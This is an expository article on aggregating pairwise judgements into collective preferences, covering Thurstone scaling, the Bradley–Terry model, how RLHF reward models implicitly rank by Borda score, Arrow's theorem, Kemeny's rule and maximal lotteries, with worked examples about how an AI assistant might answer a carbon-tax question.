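# Aggregating pairwise public judgements on contested values into collective preferences

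## Pairwise judgements and collective preferences

A pairwise judgement is one person's view of which of two options is better. City governments ask residents for these judgements when drawing up plans, and companies that build AI models ask paid raters and sometimes the public. A collective preference is the result of applying a rule to many people's judgements, such as a winning option or a ranking. Most of these rules come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Combining judgements is fairly easy to defend when people disagree only because some have the facts wrong, but harder on contested values, where informed people disagree because they weigh values differently.

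### Why ask about pairs

In October 2010 the New York City Mayor's Office opened an online consultation on its sustainability plan. The site showed each visitor two ideas, such as opening schoolyards as playgrounds and planting trees where asthma rates are high, and asked which would do more for a greener city. Visitors could answer as many pairs as they liked and add ideas of their own. *Wiki Surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2015) reports that 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses over about four months. Salganik and Levy, who built the software, chose pairs for practical reasons. Each answer takes little work, so someone with only two minutes can contribute. Respondents have to choose between ideas and can't call them all excellent. And because the site picks the pairs, a campaigner who wants to push one idea has to click through many others before it comes up.

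Pairwise comparison also avoids rating scales, which are hard to aggregate because some raters are generous and others are stingy. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reports seven experiments in which paid online workers either gave each item a number or compared items two at a time. Comparing was faster in all seven. In a task on the areas of circles, for example, the median time was 98 seconds by comparison and 181 seconds by number. Comparing also produced fewer errors in six of the seven, once the researchers had converted the numbers into comparisons (6% against 17% for the circles). The exception was a task about advertising tag-lines, which had no right answer, so "error" meant only that workers disagreed with one another. The gain in speed probably carries over to questions of value, but the gain in accuracy has no clear meaning there.

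Rating scales also do little to separate options when most of them look good. Routh, Paramasivam and colleagues (2023), in *Rating and ranking preparedness characteristics important for veterinary workplace clinical training*, studied which of 91 qualities matter most in students about to start clinical work. In an earlier survey, students had rated every theme "important" or "very important" on a seven-point scale, which gives a school with limited teaching time little help in deciding what to prioritise. Pairwise comparisons separate the scores by making respondents choose between options.

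A drawback of pairwise judgements is that the scores they produce are purely relative. As Salganik and Levy acknowledge, a pairwise answer shows which of two items a respondent prefers, but not how the respondent feels about either one. The top-ranked idea may be the one that most people dislike least. Pairwise answers also don't record intensity, meaning how strongly a person prefers one option to another, because a mild leaning and a passionate conviction produce the same click.

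*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) identifies two further things that pairwise comparisons can miss. The first is indecision, which a forced choice hides. New York's site had an "I can't decide" button, but the veterinary survey let people decline to choose only if they did not understand an option. The second is priorities that span many cases. For example, a person may want an AI assistant to treat left-wing and right-wing questions alike, but they cannot express this by choosing between two answers to a single question.

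### The preference table

The usual first step is to tally the answers in a preference table, which gives the share of people who prefer the first option to the second in each pair.

In an invented example, a user asks an AI assistant whether the government should tax carbon emissions. The assistant can state a view, give a balanced summary of the arguments, or decline to answer. Of 100 people, 51 rank stating a view first, the balanced summary second and declining last. The other 49 rank the balanced summary first, declining second and stating a view last. Each cell below shows how many people prefer the row's option to the column's.

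| | View | Balanced | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **View** | – | 51 | 51 |
| **Balanced** | 49 | – | 100 |
| **Decline** | 49 | 0 | – |

In this example, a reader could work out the rankings from the table alone. Everyone ranks the balanced summary above declining, which leaves three possible rankings, and the two 51s determine how many people hold each. Usually the table is less informative. Suppose half of a group ranks three options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would in a group spread evenly over all six possible rankings, which has no two opposing blocs. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) uses a population divided like the first group to show that pairwise data alone can conceal polarisation.

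The result a rule should return from the table depends on who needs it. A mayor with money for one project needs a winner. A planning office with several hundred proposals may want a ranking. A rule can also return a lottery, which gives each option a probability, or an acceptable set, which contains every option that meets some standard and leaves the choice to someone else. Lotteries seem less odd for language models than in politics, because the models already pick their responses partly at random. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point this out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They suggest that fairness might even count against always giving the same answer to a controversial question, since any one answer leaves out considerations that matter to one side.

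Even when the kind of output is fixed, the result can depend on the voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues also give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting rules, applied to the same honest votes, produce three different rankings, each with a different option on top.

### Mistakes and conflicts of value

*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) distinguishes two purposes for combining votes. The first is to find out which options are better. On this view, some options are better than others regardless of what anyone thinks, and each vote is noisy evidence of which ones are. The second is to reach a compromise among people who want different things, when no option is best independently of their preferences.

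The classic result on how well majority votes identify the correct answer is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that exactly one of two options is correct, and that each voter independently picks it with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (taking odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. With *p* = 0.6, three voters reach a correct majority when all three or exactly two are right, which has probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 0.648. For 101 voters, the probability is about 98%.

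The jury theorem's mathematics is sound, but its assumptions of independence and competence rarely hold at the same time. Voters share evidence, which can mislead all of them at once. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* gives the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer in the security footage. Adding jurors does not help this defendant. Conditioning on the footage can restore independence, but then each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, so the competence assumption fails. The paper instead makes the weaker assumption that, across cases, a voter's chance of being right is above one half by any given margin at least as often as it is below one half by that margin. Larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability generally levels off short of certainty.

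All of this depends on the question having a right answer. One task in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, judging which of two pairs of American cities is further apart, clearly has one. Workers got 17% of these comparisons wrong, and a map shows which ones. Pooling many people's answers to such a question is a sensible way to cancel out their mistakes.

Disputes over questions such as whether to tax carbon have no true ranking for a survey to recover, at least on the ordinary understanding of such disputes. Two people can accept the same forecast of what a carbon tax would do to fuel bills and emissions and still disagree about it, without either misreading anything, because one gives more weight to poor households today and the other to people born later. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Americans react to AI answers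 on 20 political issues, deliberately chose questions of this kind over questions like whether the climate is changing.

Some philosophers would dispute that last step because they think moral questions have correct answers too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* notes that the theorem needs only a standard of correctness that does not depend on the vote, and that a moral standard a society had already constructed for itself could qualify. The theorem could therefore apply to moral questions, but only if voters were right about them more often than wrong, and there is no independent record of the correct answers to check that against.

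Many real questions mix preference and judgement. In June 2016 British voters decided whether the United Kingdom should remain in the European Union. Dietrich and Spiekermann observe that asking people which outcome they "prefer" would invite them to report their wishes, while asking which is "better for the UK" seems to ask for a judgement that could be correct or mistaken. The ballot paper said "should", which people can read either way. One voter may have chosen Leave after forecasting little damage to trade, and another after forecasting a lot of damage and deciding that self-government was worth it. New evidence about trade could have changed the first voter's mind without changing the second's, but the count treated their votes as the same.

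The same voting rule can be used to look for a true ranking or for a consensus. Condorcet extended the fact-finding idea to several options by supposing that a voter ranks each pair correctly with some probability above one half. Conitzer and Sandholm recount that Condorcet worked out the most likely true ranking under this model for up to three options, that H. P. Young did so for any number two centuries later, and that this ranking is the one John Kemeny's voting rule selects. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots, so it also suits people who do not believe in a true ranking. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) describes their approach as a search for the closest consensus, a collective ranking as near as possible to what people said. The same ballots produce the same ranking under either interpretation, but one can tell the losing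 side that they were probably mistaken, rather than just outnumbered, only if one assumes there is a true ranking.

### Which answer do the 100 people prefer?

Suppose there were a right way to answer the carbon question and each of the 100 people had an independent 60% chance of recognising the better of two answers. In the vote between stating a view and the balanced summary, 49 votes on each side cancel, leaving two for the majority. For someone with no prior leaning, the odds that the majority is right are then (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. That is weak evidence, and asking more people would give stronger evidence. If the split instead reflects a conflict of values, asking more people would measure the split more precisely but would not resolve the conflict.

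Declining can't be the group's preferred option, since all 100 people like the balanced summary better. Stating a view beats each of the alternatives by 51 to 49, and by the most familiar standard in democratic politics that majority is enough. But the 49 rank stating a view last, while nobody ranks the balanced summary last.

Ratings collected by Stray and colleagues give some idea of how much the 51 would give up. Their 7,434 participants read AI answers on the 20 issues, some written from one side and some balanced, and rated how far they approved, on a scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1. People on the more conservative side of an issue gave answers written from their own side an average of 0.74 and balanced answers 0.68. People on the more liberal side gave the same conservative answers 0.48 and the balanced ones 0.69. Moving from the one-sided answer to the balanced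 one therefore lowered approval by 0.06 on the favoured side and raised it by 0.21 on the other. The averages hide larger drops on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%. Ratings also bring back the problem of the shared scale, and the study did not include an assistant that declines. Still, if the 100 people are anything like these participants, the narrow majority cares less about winning than the minority cares about losing, and the preference table does not record this. Choosing a rule means deciding whether this difference should count, and against how large a majority.

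Developers answer that question, often implicitly, when they train AI models on human feedback. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, a program that gives every response a single score, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a single truth, as Condorcet's model of a jury does.

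This picture may be about right for some of the data, but the annotations are a mixture. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many answers are not settled preferences, because people often make up an opinion when asked for one. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why annotators disagree in two collections of training comparisons. Annotators favoured different responses, at least one of them by more than a slight margin, in 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. In a hand-checked sample of those pairs, errors in the responses played a part in only 14% of cases in the first collection and 24% in the second. The most common cause was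 that some people like long answers and others like short ones. This difference of taste is very unlike a disagreement about abortion or carbon taxes, but it is no more a mistake. Reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on these comparisons nevertheless favoured one response about as firmly where the annotators had split as where they had agreed.

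## Fitting everyone's choices to one scale

A reward model gives each response a single score, however much the people who supplied the comparisons disagreed. Psychologists began turning comparisons into scores this way about a century ago, first to measure sensations, such as how heavy a weight feels, and soon after to measure opinions and values.

### Thurstone's law

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which starts from one observer comparing two things, such as two specimens of handwriting. Each specimen produces a reaction in the observer, which Thurstone called a "discriminal process". This reaction varies from one occasion to the next, and the observer prefers whichever specimen seems better at the time. The closer the specimens are in quality, the more mixed the verdicts will be over repeated comparisons. The share of verdicts going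 each way therefore indicates how far apart the specimens lie on a scale that nobody can observe directly.

Suppose the reactions to each specimen follow a normal distribution with average *S* and standard deviation σ. Thurstone's law is then

*S*₁ − *S*₂ = *x*₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Here *x*₁₂ is the share of verdicts for the first specimen, converted into standard deviations of the normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two reactions, and ρ is their correlation. In this form the law has more unknowns than data, so researchers simplify it. The most popular simplification, Case V, assumes that reactions to all the options have the same spread and are uncorrelated. The square root is then the same for every pair, so *x*₁₂ alone gives the distance.

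Thurstone also applied the law to groups. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), the shares come from many observers who each judged a pair once, rather than from one observer who judged it many times. The spread within one person is momentary variation in perception, but the spread across a group also includes lasting differences between people. A 50–50 split could come from one person who can barely tell two weights apart or from a town divided between firm supporters and firm opponents of a new road, and the law would place both pairs at distance zero.

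In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone admitted that he had made "compromises that the psychophysicist would not tolerate" in extending the method to values. But he observed that similar logical handicaps had not made such methods less popular for grading handwriting and English composition.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The model that AI developers use is a close relative of Case V. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked out the same model in 1929 for scoring tournaments. It gives each option a latent utility *u*, an unobserved number, and sets the chance that someone prefers A to B at

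P(A over B) = *F*(*u*(A) − *u*(B)), where *F*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

*F* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the utilities are equal. Thurstone's Case V uses the cumulative normal curve instead, and the two are hard to tell apart in practice. *F* gives the same probabilities as drawing one marble at random from a bag with e^*u*(A) marbles for A and e^*u*(B) for B. With two marbles for A and one for B, A wins two times in three.

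Fitting the model means finding the utilities that make the observed answers most probable. If *n*(A,B) people chose A over B, the quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood, the sum over all ordered pairs of

*n*(A,B) × log *F*(*u*(A) − *u*(B))

Training a reward model usually means minimising the same sum with its sign reversed. Only differences between utilities matter, so one option's utility can be fixed at zero.

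Zermelo found a simple procedure that converges on the solution, which no formula gives directly. It starts with any positive number of marbles for each option. Each round replaces every option's number with its total wins divided by a sum over its opponents. Each opponent adds to that sum the number of comparisons between the two options, divided by their current combined marbles. The rounds repeat until the numbers settle.

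Among the 100 people judging answers to the carbon-tax question, the balanced summary wins 149 comparisons (49 against stating a view and 100 against declining), stating a view wins 102, and declining wins 49. If every option starts with one marble, the first round gives 1.49, 1.02 and 0.49. Further rounds widen the gaps, and the numbers settle at about 2.03, 1 and 0.45 when scaled so that stating a view has exactly one marble. These correspond to utilities of 0.71, 0 and −0.80.

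An option that won every comparison would have no finite utility, because raising its utility would always improve the fit. The balanced summary beats declining 100 to 0, but its utility is finite because it loses some comparisons with stating a view. Developers can also prevent the problem by adding a small penalty for large utilities, a variant that *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) analyses.

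### What the model assumes

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each option has a single utility, whatever it is compared with. This means that odds multiply: if A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, then A should beat C by 6 to 1. In the carbon example, stating a view narrowly beats the balanced summary, and the balanced summary unanimously beats declining. Under the model, stating a view should therefore beat declining overwhelmingly, but it wins only 51 to 49.

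The model also assumes that everyone has the same chance of choosing A over B and that the noise in each answer is independent, so a person's past answers predict their next one no better than a stranger's do. But among the 100 people, a person's answer on one pair can reveal their answer on another. All 51 who prefer stating a view to the balanced summary also prefer stating a view to declining, and none of the other 49 do.

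These assumptions together imply stochastic transitivity, a version of "if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C" for choices that involve chance. The weak form requires that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. The strong form requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is more frequent. The Bradley–Terry model implies both. The carbon table satisfies the weak form, since 51% is more than half, but falls far short of the strong form, which would require 100%.

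Each of the 100 people in the example ranks the options consistently, so the failure comes entirely from pooling people whose rankings differ. A single person can also break the assumption. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that a person's choices can be circular when different attributes of the options decide different comparisons.

### Why the scores follow the Borda order

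Even when all these assumptions are false, the fitted utilities rank the options by Borda score, provided the data cover every pair equally and each option can take any score. An option's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options in the set.

The proof takes only a few lines. Write P(A,B) for the observed share who prefer A to B. If A's utility rises slightly, the log-likelihood (per person) changes at a rate equal to the sum, over every other option B, of

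P(A,B) − *F*(*u*(A) − *u*(B))

As A's utility increases, the fit changes at a rate equal to A's observed share minus its predicted share, summed over A's opponents. At the best fit this rate must be zero, because otherwise changing A's utility would improve the fit. So each option's predicted shares add up to the same total as its observed shares, even if the prediction for every pair is wrong. That total is the option's Borda score multiplied by the number of opponents.

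It remains to show that a higher total means a higher utility. Add one half to both totals, as if each option also met itself and tied. The predicted total for A is now the value, at *t* = *u*(A), of

*G*(*t*) = sum over all options B of *F*(*t* − *u*(B))

The function *G* is the same for every option and always increases with *t*, so ranking options by total gives the same order as ranking them by utility. A penalty on the squared scores doesn't change this order, because it only adds another increasing term to *G*.

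Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of totals to Zermelo's 1929 paper. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Lester Ford in 1957. All of them assumed that the model had generated the data, so they had no reason to see it as a voting rule. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, stated the link to Borda in roughly its present form. *Distributional Preference Learning* then applied it to AI training, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) derives it directly from voters' rankings.

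So a developer who fits the model to conflicting judgements just to estimate quality is in effect holding an election under a particular voting rule. In the carbon example, the winning fit gives these predictions:

| Comparison | Observed (of 100) | Predicted (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced over view | 49 | 67 |
| View over decline | 51 | 69 |
| Balanced over decline | 100 | 82 |

The model is off by 18 points on every pair. With three options the errors have to be equal in size, because the model must match each option's total, so an error on one of an option's pairs has to be cancelled by an opposite error on its other pair. The error in the top row matters most, because the model predicts that the balanced summary would beat stating a view 67 times in 100, when it actually loses.

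A majority prefers stating a view to each of the other options, which makes it the Condorcet winner, but the fit ranks it second, behind the balanced summary. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts such reversals among the known failures that reward models inherit from Borda. Others would call the balanced summary a sensible compromise. Voting theorists have argued about this since the eighteenth century, and the statistics do not settle it.

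Small choices in preparing the data can change the rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce the answers on each pair to a majority verdict before fitting, and discard the size of the majority as noise. The fit then ranks the options by how many head-to-head contests each wins, so stating a view would come first. The mix of pairs also matters. If the organisers asked about stating a view and the balanced summary 25 times as often as about the other two pairs, stating a view would again win narrowly, even with the same 100 people holding the same opinions.

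### Scoring options by their features

The Borda result requires a separate, freely adjustable score for each option, which is possible in a consultation with three options or three hundred. A language model can produce an unlimited number of responses, most of which no annotator will see, so its developers need a reward model that computes a score from a response's features. The simplest reward model represents a response as a list of numbers and scores it with a weighted sum of them. Fitting the model means choosing these weights, so changing them to correct one comparison also shifts many others.

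Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that under this restriction the best-fitting weights can give one option a higher score than another even when everyone prefers the other. This can happen with Bradley–Terry and with any other method that minimises a convex penalty on wrongly ordered pairs, apart from some degenerate penalties. Bradley–Terry respects unanimous preferences when scores are unrestricted, as does every standard voting rule in the classical setting.

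A version of their example shows how this happens. Suppose an AI assistant's answers have two features, how firmly they take a side and how many arguments they give, each measured from a baseline. Two thirds of the voters like both features equally. The other third dislike firmness and don't care how many arguments an answer gives.

| Answer | Firmness | Arguments | Value to two thirds | Value to one third | Fitted score |
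|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.48 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

The full set also contains near-copies of A and B, each 0.01 less firm than the original. Everyone prefers C′ to C. The majority values the extra argument more than the lost firmness, and the minority likes the lower firmness. But the fitted weights are about 0.46 for firmness and only 0.02 for arguments, so C′ scores below C.

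The fit misorders C′ and C because of the other comparisons. Of the 15 pairs the six answers make, 12 compare answers from different clusters. Voters split two to one on all 12, preferring A to B, B to C and A to C. The scores that best match these votes are evenly spaced, with B about halfway between A and C. But A and B contain the same amount of argument and C contains less, so any substantial weight on arguments would lift B well above the midpoint. The fit therefore puts almost no weight on arguments, the one feature that would have placed C′ correctly. Correcting the order of C′ and C would improve the likelihood only very slightly on that pair, because their features barely differ, and would worsen it on the 12 pairs between clusters.

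Using a more flexible reward model does not remove the problem in general, as Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. They replace the weighted sum with a polynomial of any fixed degree and still find a failure with two features and three voters, though their counterexample needs more options as the degree rises, from 8 at degree 2 to 112 at degree 10. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, given a suitable limit on the size of the parameters. More flexibility can therefore prevent the failure on small sets of options, but no fixed amount is enough for all sets.

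These results are existence proofs built from carefully placed options, so they do not show how often a working reward model reverses a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical. Real reward models usually learn the features along with the weights, which the linear version does not allow. Unanimity is also rare among large groups of annotators. It is more common in the setting that interests Hollender and Kraiczy, where the "voters" are a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and one response can easily be better than another on every principle.

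The proofs show that the Borda result cannot be assumed to hold for a reward model that scores responses by their features. As a remedy, Ge and colleagues construct a rule that excludes in advance any ranking that would overturn a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy instead keep the ordinary fitting method and change the data. They show that when scores are weighted sums of features, and under some further assumptions, unanimous preferences survive if the differences between paired options are spread evenly across all directions of the feature space and the two options in every pair are the same distance apart. Real comparison data will not be this uniform, but developers could make it more so by choosing or reweighting pairs.

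### When one scale is good enough

One scale works well when people judge the same thing and their answers differ mainly because of error, as with distances between cities. It may also work for a question of taste or value if most people lean the same way and the rest are close to indifferent.

When the data cover every pair well, fitting the model is an indirect way of computing the Borda order, and it gives that order whether or not the model is true. If many pairs are missing, the model fills them in using its assumptions. For example, the balanced summary beats declining 100 to 0, while stating a view only just beats declining. If nobody had asked the 100 people to compare the balanced summary with stating a view, the fitted model would predict that the balanced summary was certain to win. In fact it loses 49 to 51. Large consultations, where hundreds of ideas make tens of thousands of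 pairs, depend heavily on this kind of inference.

The most direct check is to compare the observed and predicted shares for each pair. A chi-squared test adds up the squared differences, each divided by its variance under the model. If the three shares in the carbon table had each come from a separate sample of 100 people, the total would be about 52. If the model were correct, the total would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty, so the test would reject the model.

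Summary measures of fit can be misleadingly high. William Revelle's software for Thurstone scaling reports one minus the ratio of the sum of squared misses to the sum of squared observed shares. According to its documentation, 100 random rankings produce a practically perfect score, "even though the data are meaningless". This happens because random rankings give shares near 50% and the model predicts 50%, so the misses are tiny compared with the shares. The same formula gives the Bradley–Terry fit 0.90 out of 1 on the off-diagonal cells of the carbon table, even though the fit predicts the wrong winner in the closest contest.

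When a model fits badly, the pattern of its errors can help identify a better one. Thurstone's *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932) gives a criterion for choosing between Case V and Case III, which lets each option have its own spread. The spread is wide for an option that some people love and others hate, and narrow for one that nearly everyone finds tolerable. If stating a view has a spread a hundred times that of the other two answers, Case III can reproduce the carbon table to within about one point per pair. The three averages are then very close together, so most of the information is in the spreads, which a plain ranking leaves out.

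A model can fit the table well even when people disagree. Two opposed blocs of equal size can split every pair 50–50, and a Bradley–Terry model with equal scores fits that perfectly. Detecting the split requires more than one answer from each person, so organisers can repeat a question after a while and count how many people give the same answer. For the choice between the balanced summary and stating a view, the fitted model predicts that a person's two answers will match 56% of the time, the same rate as for two strangers. If nearly everyone repeats their first answer, the variation comes from differences between people, and treating it as noise is a mistake.

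## Majority cycles and the rules that deal with them

Among the 100 people, one ranking agrees with every majority. But sometimes majorities form a cycle: a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. Every ranking then contradicts at least one of these majorities, so a rule has to overrule a majority, pick at random or leave options unranked.

### How consistent people produce a cycle

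Suppose the organisers put the carbon-tax example to a different 100 people. Thirty-five want the assistant to be forthcoming, so they rank stating a view first, the balanced summary second and declining last. Another 33 worry about the assistant's influence on voters, so they rank the balanced summary first, declining second and stating a view last. The other 32 would like the assistant to stay out of politics, but think that if it does speak, an open opinion is more honest than a show of balance. They rank declining first, stating a view second and the balanced summary last.

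| | View | Balanced | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **View** | – | 67 | 35 |
| **Balanced** | 33 | – | 68 |
| **Decline** | 65 | 32 | – |

Stating a view beats the balanced summary by 67 to 33, the balanced summary beats declining by 68 to 32, and declining beats stating a view by 65 to 35. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the totals form a cycle because a different pair of camps makes up each majority.

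The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this cycle. Stating a view wins 102 comparisons, the balanced summary 101 and declining 97, so the fitted utilities are almost equal (0.03, 0.01 and −0.04). The model predicts that no pair splits more unevenly than 52 to 48, but every pair splits about two to one. Someone who saw only the scores would think that people found the three answers about equally good.

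No other set of scores could agree with all three majorities either. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that if no pair ties, it is possible to score the majority's choice higher in every pair exactly when there is no cycle. They also show that some three of the options in any longer cycle form a cycle themselves, so checking every set of three options is enough to detect whether a cycle exists.

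Consistent individual rankings limit how strong a three-way cycle can be. A person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the cycle's three majorities, so among 100 people the majorities can total at most 200 judgements. In this example, they total exactly 200. If the same people judge all three pairs and all three majorities exceed two thirds, some of them must have given cyclic answers.

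David McGarvey proved in 1953 that people with consistent rankings can produce any pattern of majority wins and ties. His method adds two people for each pair that should have a winner. To make A beat B, one person ranks A first, B second and the remaining options after them in any order. The other ranks the remaining options first, in the reverse order, then A, then B. Both prefer A to B, and they cancel out on every other pair. The cycle above takes six people, two with each of the three rankings, and every majority is 4 to 2.

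### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn people's rankings into a collective ranking in an acceptable way. The collective ranking may contain ties, but it has to compare every pair of options and cannot go in circles. Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite number of people, no rule satisfies all four of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a collective ranking whatever rankings people hold.
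- The Pareto principle: if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preference between any two options always becomes the collective one, whatever everyone else thinks.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B, and not on where anyone places a third option.

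Nearly every voting rule in use meets the first three conditions. Independence is much harder to satisfy, but it prevents vote splitting. Maskin (2025), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, gives an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio; and 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Rubio splits the opposing vote, so Trump has the most first places and wins under the usual plurality count, even though 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him. Under a rule that satisfies independence, Rubio's place in the rankings cannot affect the order of the other two.

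The proof is short for rules that treat all people alike and all options alike. Suppose a third of a group ranks A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Under independence, the rule ranks each pair using only people's preferences between those two options, so it must treat the three pairs in the same way. Ranking the majority's choice higher in every pair creates a cycle, and so does ranking it lower, so the rule must tie all three pairs. Independence then requires a tie whenever two thirds of a group this size prefer one option to another.

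Now suppose one third of people rank the options A, B, C, another third rank them B, A, C, and the last third rank them A, C, B. Two thirds prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C, so A ties with B and B ties with C, which means A ties with C. But everyone prefers A to C, so the Pareto principle requires A to rank above C. Arrow's full theorem also covers rules that give some people more weight than others.

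Taking a majority vote on each pair satisfies every condition of Arrow's theorem except unrestricted domain, because it returns no ranking when the majorities form a cycle. Borda, Copeland and Kemeny always return a ranking but violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. Maximal lotteries and selective aggregation avoid the theorem by not returning a complete ranking.

### Copeland's and Kemeny's rules

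Copeland's rule ranks options by how many head-to-head majorities they win. In a three-option cycle, each option wins one, so all three tie.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that when developers fit a reward model to majority labels, they rank options by how many pairwise majorities each one wins. Majority labels treat every majority as 100 to 0, so an option's Borda total equals its number of wins.

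Xiao and colleagues add that developers usually pay only one annotator per pair, which makes every split 100 to 0 anyway. The fitted model then ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever the data contain one, and they offer this as a reason why standard training works so well. But that winner is based on one person's answer per pair, and the whole group's majorities may favour a different option. If a different, randomly chosen member of the original group judges each of the three pairs, the balanced summary wins both its contests 49% of the time. The option of stating a view, which is the group's actual Condorcet winner, wins both of its contests only 26% of the time. In the remaining 25% of cases, the three answers form a cycle, although the group's majorities do not.

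Kemeny's rule picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots, and it does produce a winner in the cyclic group. That ranking puts stating a view first, the balanced summary second and declining last. It contradicts 33 people on one pair, 32 on another and 65 on the third, 130 disagreements in total, while the other five rankings have between 134 and 170. When three options form a cycle, Kemeny's rule overrules the smallest majority, here the 65 people who prefer declining to stating a view. The top option therefore loses to the bottom one by 65 to 35, and the only justification to offer the 65 is that the other two majorities were slightly larger.

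### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A maximal lottery chooses among the options at random, with probabilities set so that no option or other lottery beats it on average. Halpern and colleagues credit the idea to Germain Kreweras and its systematic development to Peter Fishburn.

To find it, start with the margins. In the cyclic group, stating a view beats the balanced summary by 34 votes, the balanced summary beats declining by 36, and declining beats stating a view by 30. Let *v*, *b* and *d* be the probabilities of stating a view, giving the balanced summary and declining. Against a rival that always states a view, the lottery wins by 30 when it draws declining, loses by 34 when it draws the balanced summary, and otherwise ties. The average margins against the three possible rivals are:

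- always stating a view: 30*d* − 34*b*
- always giving the balanced summary: 34*v* − 36*d*
- always declining: 36*b* − 30*v*

None of these may be negative, which in a three-way cycle requires all three to be zero. The solution is *v* = 36%, *b* = 30% and *d* = 34%. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Stating a view gets the largest share because declining, the only option that beats it, loses its other contest by the largest margin of the three.

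The lottery's result also depends on whether declining is an option. If the organisers had offered only stating a view and the balanced summary, the lottery would always select stating a view. With declining included, it selects the balanced summary 30% of the time.

A maximal lottery always chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one, so it does not give each camp a share of the outcome in proportion to its size. In the original group, stating a view is the Condorcet winner, so the 49 get nothing. If two of the 51 switched to the balanced summary, the lottery would choose that every time instead.

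Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, applies the same idea to a language model's policy, the probabilities with which it gives each possible response to a prompt. Developers first train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts what share of people would prefer the first, without scoring either response separately. They then set up a game between two policies, each rewarded for producing the response that more people would prefer. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither would do better if it alone were changed. Halpern and colleagues explain that, for one prompt with a fixed list of responses, an equilibrium policy is a maximal lottery, provided that the developers don't also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. In practice, developers usually do add this penalty. They also can't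 list every possible response, so they approximate the equilibrium by training the model against versions of itself.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or this penalty, the resulting policy mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. A cycle alone is not enough, as one of their examples shows. Three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% support, so the policy always gives the fourth. In the cyclic carbon example, the policy would vary its answers. A policy trained only to maximise a Bradley–Terry reward would always state a view, because the response stating it won 102 comparisons and the balanced summary won 101.

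Lotteries may also do well by people's average welfare, but that depends on the intensity of their preferences.

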